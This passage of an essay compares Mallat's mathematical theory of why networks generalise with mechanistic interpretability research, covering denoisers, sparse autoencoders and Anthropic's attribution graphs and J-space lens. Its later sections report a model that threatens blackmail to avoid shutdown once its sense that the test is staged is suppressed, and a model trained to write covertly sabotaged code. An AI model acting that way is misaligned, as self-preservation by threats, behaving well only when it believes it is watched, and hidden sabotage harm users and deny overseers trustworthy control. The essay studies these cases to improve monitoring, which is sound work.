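However, Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian version of the model inadequate for scattering networks trained on ImageNet at practical widths. They also think it fails for ordinary networks that learn their spatial filters, because those filters become tuned to particular frequencies and orientations, which a single Gaussian cannot produce. They suggest richer distributions for both cases but did not test them. They checked the rotation of the covariances only on CIFAR-10, and they have no theory of why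 training should preserve the structure. The model also does not predict C_j, so one has to measure it in a trained network. Guth and Ménard add that the channel directions are hard to visualise or interpret, so we know that about 30 of them matter in a certain layer but not what they represent.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) responds to a report by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell from raw weights what a small network has learned to do. Ahmed gave a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, every weight of small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no way to run them. It correctly identified the dataset as CIFAR-10, with 90% and 92% confidence, and noticed that the output weights split the ten classes into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, the model still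 found the groups, but it was wrong about every pair of classes it then tried to interpret, apparently because it relied on the usual order. It also guessed CIFAR-10 when the weights were scrambled, with 45% confidence.

The checked successes were at the two ends of the network, where pixels and classes fix the meaning of the numbers. The middle layers, where random bases are the problem, yielded nothing reliable. But according to its own report, the model only sampled those layers, and Ahmed ran most tests only once, so the experiment is consistent with Mallat's obstacle but is only a weak test of it.

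### Two image generators that agree

Mallat's other recent work on trained networks concerns image generators, and it bears more directly on generalisation. A diffusion model contains a network f that removes noise. During training it receives y = x + z, a clean image x plus random noise z of strength σ, and adjusts its weights to make the average of ‖x − f(y)‖² small. The best possible answer is E[x | y], the average of all clean images that could lie behind y, weighted by how probable they are. A classical formula connects this average to the probability density p_σ of noisy images:

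∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y)/σ².

The step from the noisy image to the denoised one points towards more probable images. A generator starts from pure noise and takes many such steps. A perfect denoiser would therefore contain the whole probability distribution of images. The curse of dimensionality should make that distribution impossible to learn from any realistic number of examples.

Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat (2023) tested whether networks learn such a distribution in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They divided face photographs, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, into two non-overlapping sets, trained one network on each, and had both networks generate faces from the same noise. When each set had 1 to 100 images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000 images, the results resembled distorted training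 images. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the images in either set.

This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a good test score, because it shows that the result no longer depends on which examples the network saw. It doesn't show that the result is correct, since two networks of the same design could share the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat correctness as a separate question and judge it by the quality of the pictures, though they acknowledge that good pictures don't guarantee it. The number 100,000 is specific to these faces and this network, because the amount of data needed depends on the size and complexity of the images relative to the network's capacity.

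### Ripples along the contours

What do the networks bring to the task that lets 100,000 images suffice? The denoisers have no offsets, so for a given input y the network acts as multiplication by a matrix, its Jacobian ∇f(y). This matrix is approximately symmetric, which allows the decomposition

f(y) = Σ_k λ_k(y) ⟨y, e_k(y)⟩ e_k(y).

The network measures how much of each pattern e_k the noisy image contains, multiplies that amount by λ_k, and adds the scaled patterns together. It keeps a pattern with λ_k near 1 and removes one with λ_k near 0. Older denoisers used a fixed set of patterns, such as wavelets, but the network's patterns depend on the image. In a portrait, they look like ripples along the outline of the face and across its smooth areas, and the ripples get finer as λ_k falls. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

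In 2008, Peyré and Mallat constructed similar patterns called "bandlets", oscillations that follow contours, for images made of smooth regions with smooth borders. In theory, the lowest achievable squared error for such images falls like (σ²)^(α/(α+1)) as the noise variance σ² decreases, where α measures the images' smoothness. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 synthetic images of this kind, and the networks' error fell at close to the theoretical rate for each α they tried.

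They also looked for cases where the ripples would be the wrong choice. Images of a single disk vary in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness, and background brightness. An ideal denoiser for weak noise would keep five patterns and discard the rest. The trained network kept those five but also kept ripples along the edge and in the background, so some noise survived. Rearranging the pixels of every face image in the same way destroys the contours, and the network did substantially worse on these images than on normal faces. Since the ripples appear even where they do harm, they must come partly from the network and its training, not only from the data.

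These tests partly answer Mallat's question for one type of network: it generalises on photographs because its built-in preference suits them. The source of this preference is less clear. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suppose that convolutions produce the waves and that the rectifiers adapt them to the contours, but they have no formal definition of the class of patterns. In *MGD* (2026), Lempereur, Cuvelle–Magar and colleagues, including Mallat, still describe the effect of training that lets such networks generalise as "not well understood".

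### Inside the middle of a denoiser

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, examined the activations of a similar network. They trained it without labels on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The network is a UNet, which shrinks the image in stages, processes it in a middle block of 512 channels, and enlarges it again. They averaged each channel's activation over all positions, turning each image into a list of 512 numbers.

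They chose the middle block because the lists become sparser there and change little in direction as the noise varies. Each image activates roughly 100 to 150 of the 512 channels. Some channels respond to most images and are hard to interpret. Others respond to very few, and the pictures that activate them most have something obvious in common, such as dog faces, a bird on a branch or a regular lattice.

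To find out what the 512 numbers preserve, Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated new images from them. They started with noise and alternated denoising steps with small corrections that brought the image's numbers closer to those of a target photograph. The results shared the target's layout and kinds of detail without copying it. When they grouped images with similar numbers, the clusters matched the general look of a scene better than its official label. Dogs clustered by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced.

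This is the most direct support so far for Mallat's remark that deep layers behave as if they held dictionaries. It is hard to reconcile with the rainbow model, in which single neurons mean nothing, but the two results concern different networks, and the Gaussian model had already failed on ImageNet. The difference also has a mathematical reason. If only 100 of a layer's 512 numbers are non-zero, a random rotation makes nearly all of them non-zero, so a sparse layer has preferred axes that a rotation would destroy. How often single channels are meaningful therefore has to be measured in each network. Kadkhodaie and colleagues inferred the channels' meanings from the images that excite them most. They did not switch off the dog-face channel to see whether the network got worse at denoising dogs.

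### The connection with physics

Physicists use a method called the renormalisation group to study systems in which many particles interact at many scales. They average out the finest details, work out how the remaining quantities interact, and repeat, which replaces one very hard problem with a series of easier ones. Mallat told Foffano that networks aggregate variables in the same progressive way, and that machine learning could extend the method to turbulence and the distribution of matter in the universe, where it has failed because of long-range interactions.

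To generate such fields, Lempereur and colleagues choose a list of statistics φ(x), here built from scattering coefficients, and measure their averages in the data. Among all distributions with those averages, they aim for the one with maximum entropy, which adds no other structure and has the form p(x) = e^(−θ·φ(x))/Z. Their algorithm gradually turns noise into samples while keeping the averages on a set path to their measured values. They applied it to turbulent flows, cosmological fields and the S&P 500 share index. What this generator has learned is known because its statistics are chosen explicitly, but it can only reproduce structure that those statistics capture, and the applications do not include photographs of objects.

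### Transformers and language

Little of this carries over to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Transformers combine information from different positions through a mechanism called attention. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found no adaptive ripples in image generators built from transformers. Generalisation in those networks was associated with local attention, in which each position draws mainly on its neighbours, and forcing attention to be more local improved generalisation. So the ripples do not explain generalisation in all denoisers, even those for images.

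Shared weight directions may be more widespread. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 image transformers, 50 LLaMA language models and 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. They found that, within one architecture, a small number of weight directions accounts for most of the variation between models, and they cite the rainbow paper as early evidence of these directions. But an adapter is a small correction to an existing model, so all 500 Mistral adapters start from the same weights and axes, which avoids the problem of random starts that the rainbow model was meant to solve. Kaushik and colleagues also don't explain what the shared directions represent, or sample a working language model from them as Guth and colleagues did with an image classifier.

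## How does this approach compare with mechanistic interpretability?

Unlike Mallat, researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with a trained network, often a commercial language model, and try to identify its parts and work out what each one does. Far more people do this than work with Mallat. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Mallat's portrait in CNRS News doesn't mention the field, and the comparison here is not his.

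### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Researchers call a direction in that space a feature if the model uses it to represent something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme.

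One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find features by looking at single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions have to overlap.

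For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. We can point the features 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and replacing a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. The scheme works well as long as few features are present at once. But the first neuron takes part in all three features, so it would be hard to interpret on its own.

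A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a small auxiliary network that takes a list of activations a and computes

α = ρ(Ea + b), â = Dα + c,

where α has many more entries than a. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make ‖a − â‖² small while keeping most entries of α at zero. Each column of D is then a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it.

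A sparse autoencoder is close to the sparse coding that Mallat's group put on top of scattering in 2019. If we start the iterative thresholding algorithm from zero, its first round computes ρ(εDᵀβ − ελ), which has the same form as the autoencoder's first step. The autoencoder in effect stops after one round and learns a separate matrix E to compensate. Its code is no longer guaranteed to solve the minimisation problem. The 2019 network lost the same guarantee when a second matrix replaced Dᵀ.

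The similarity goes back at least to 1993, when Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit, an algorithm that describes a signal using patterns from a large dictionary. It finds the pattern that best matches the signal, subtracts the matching amount, and repeats the search on what remains. Mallat told CNRS News that a large dictionary is like a rich vocabulary, which lets a writer use shorter sentences instead of long circumlocutions. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a computer learn the dictionary from natural photographs, and the patterns it found were like those that cells in the brain's first visual area respond to. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Olshausen and Field's paper alongside the recent work on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders differ from the earlier work mainly in their data, since they learn a dictionary for a network's activations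 instead of for images or sounds.

Mallat's view that a vision network begins with a wavelet transform also matches a finding from mechanistic interpretability. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues examined an image classifier neuron by neuron and found that its first layer consists largely of Gabor filters, which are essentially wavelets.

### How Anthropic traced one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues described the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic was then selling. In one experiment they asked it to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

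To find out, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model, which uses 30 million sparse features in place of the original model's neurons. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they predict a block of neurons' output instead of reconstructing its activations. For each prompt, the researchers added correction terms wherever the replacement differed from the original. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and held them fixed. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later one, and they drew the result as an attribution graph. After deleting weak connections and grouping similar features by hand, they found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". They also found a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

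The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

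More surprisingly, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were often active before the line began. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Without insertions, they found such features in about half of the poems they examined, so Claude may not always choose the rhyme in advance, or the replacement model may lack the relevant features.

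These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then reveals only a small fraction of the mechanism. Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. For instance, when the model answered questions about opposites, the "antonym" features affected the answer "large" mostly by changing where the model attended, which the graph could not show. Most of the mathematics from Mallat's group also does not apply to attention, so neither programme has a good account of the component that distinguishes transformers from older networks.

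### Why an answer is right, and what produced it

Mallat asks why a whole class of networks gives right answers on new inputs, while the Dallas experiment shows what one model did with one sentence. These questions overlap less than one might expect, but another example from the same paper shows where they do.

To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates the sum while a separate set of features computes the last digit. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and others had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a journal citation, where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995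 to 1998.

The graph shows how the model generalises to an unfamiliar table by reusing an addition mechanism from elsewhere. But it does not show why training produced a reusable mechanism instead of thousands of memorised sums, or how many examples that took. Mallat wants a theory that explains both. Such a theory would not have predicted the peculiar way this model adds, though. Claude's own explanation did not reveal it either, because Claude described carrying the 1 as schoolchildren do.

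The two approaches also offer different kinds of evidence. Mallat's stability theorem covers every image and every small deformation, but scattering alone classifies photographs poorly. The interventions on Claude were done on a model that people were using, though they cover only a few prompts and there is no guarantee that the results hold for others. Interventions also test causes. A mechanistic interpretability researcher who found something like the dog-face channel in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' denoiser would normally switch it off next to see how the output changed.

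### From full explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses a different tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used a Jacobian, which is a matrix of sensitivities, to find the ripples in their denoisers. They computed it for a single image, while the lens averages it over many positions in text. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate Jacobian to each group, and giving little weight to groups with poor readouts.

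The lens picks out a set of patterns that Anthropic calls the J-space. It holds only tens of concepts at a time, and more than 90% of the model's internal activity lies outside it. When Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the word "spider" appeared in the J-space although nobody had written it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. When Anthropic removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

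Anthropic also used the lens on a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model never did so, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had therefore depended at least partly on recognising that the scenario was staged, which counting right and wrong answers would not have revealed.

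Mechanistic interpretability once had an aim closer to Mallat's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team had long worked towards fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. By December 2026, its priorities had shifted substantially towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad intentions that don't appear in the text they produce. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

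### Are the features really there?

A mathematician would want to know whether a decomposition is unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case, where 1 means identical directions. For the language model Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% were shared, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

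Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so one autoencoder can miss things that another finds. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way of dividing the space of activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. An older type of autoencoder with a different sparsity penalty was more stable, so the result depends partly on the design.

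The rotations in the rainbow model cannot explain this disagreement. Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders applied to the same trained network, so the axes were the same and the differences came from the autoencoders.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises two replies that soften this result. Lan and colleagues found that different dictionaries span similar spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. Different autoencoders often seem to learn the same subspace but different directions within it, much as groups of directions in the rainbow experiments can be more reproducible than single neurons.

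Ghosh and colleagues' experiments show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning stable features. They compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features closely matched, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. They also prove that the features will eventually agree as the data grow, provided that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for a large language model. The objection also applies to Mallat's approach, because the 2019 scattering network learned its dictionary by gradient descent, and training from a different random start might have produced different patterns.

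A second test was whether the features are useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that they had trained detectors of harmful requests on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) absent from the training set. A linear probe, which classifies prompts using a weighted sum of the raw activations, was almost perfect even on the new prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training set. One using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

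Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. One objection is that these comparisons are unfair to autoencoders, which are tools for exploration. A probe needs labelled examples of harmful requests, so it can find only what someone already knows to look for, whereas an autoencoder can suggest unexpected features. Smith and colleagues accept much of this. Their autoencoders revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the researchers then removed, although they think they could have found these differences in other ways.

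By late 2026, researchers disagreed even about whether superposition was the right explanation. Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 study of image classifiers, now thinks that its main example of superposition was a misreading. Improving the classifier's architecture, without changing its size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. From preliminary checks, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

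Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from superposition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They point out that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would be hard to read, because all the features share a narrow channel, so two unrelated features can appear strongly connected.

If Cammarata is right, the Gaussian rainbow model, in which single neurons mean little, describes modern language models poorly. But Cammarata's percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job, so I don't think the question is settled.

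### What a theory of generalisation would leave out

Mechanistic interpretability researchers could object that Mallat's main results concern images, sounds, molecules and physical fields, while safety researchers worry about language models. One could answer that the theory is young and will cover language later. A deeper objection would remain even if the theory were complete.

Anthropic's 2026 study includes a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Its answers to ordinary programming requests could look unremarkable, but its J-space contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud" from the start of the response. Such words were absent from an unmodified model's J-space. A theorem explaining why networks with this architecture generalise from their training data would apply to both models. The sabotaging model might have generalised very well, having learned from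 its examples to sabotage programs it had never seen. To tell the two models apart, someone has to examine their weights or activations.

The best reply on Mallat's behalf is that an intervention shows only what happens on the prompts researchers try, and a dangerous model may behave differently on others. Extending a finding to untested inputs requires some theory of how the model generalises. Lindsey comes close to conceding this in the update, which lists the basic science of generalisation among the team's research directions. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. Anthropic would like to know in advance how widely such training will generalise, which it cannot learn by examining a finished model.

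Even so, Mallat's results do not yet give Anthropic the theory it needs. The two image generators that agreed were producing the kind of faces they had been trained on. A model trained to be honest in conversation and then used as a software agent faces data unlike what it was trained on, and agreement on familiar data does not show what the model will do in that setting.

### Between the two programmes

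Some researchers both dissect trained networks and construct simpler models. At a 2023 meeting for Mallat's sixtieth birthday, the statistician Bin Yu presented adaptive wavelet distillation. Yu (2023) explains in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks towards Trustworthiness* that the method grew out of an attempt to interpret networks trained on a cosmology problem. It adjusts the shape of a wavelet until a few wavelet coefficients capture what matters to a trained network's predictions. A simple model that uses those coefficients can then replace the network. Yu reports that the resulting models were interpretable and more accurate than the deep networks, both on the cosmology problem and on one from cell biology. Researchers thus use the network to find a better formula, and Mallat hoped for the same in quantum chemistry. But wavelets suit both kinds of data, and it is unclear what could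 be used in their place for language.

OpenAI tried a different combination in November 2025, training transformers with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which should make the circuit behind a given behaviour small enough to follow. Like Mallat's group, OpenAI changed the network to make it easier to understand. But the constraint doesn't specify what the neurons compute, so researchers still have to discover by experiment what each circuit does.
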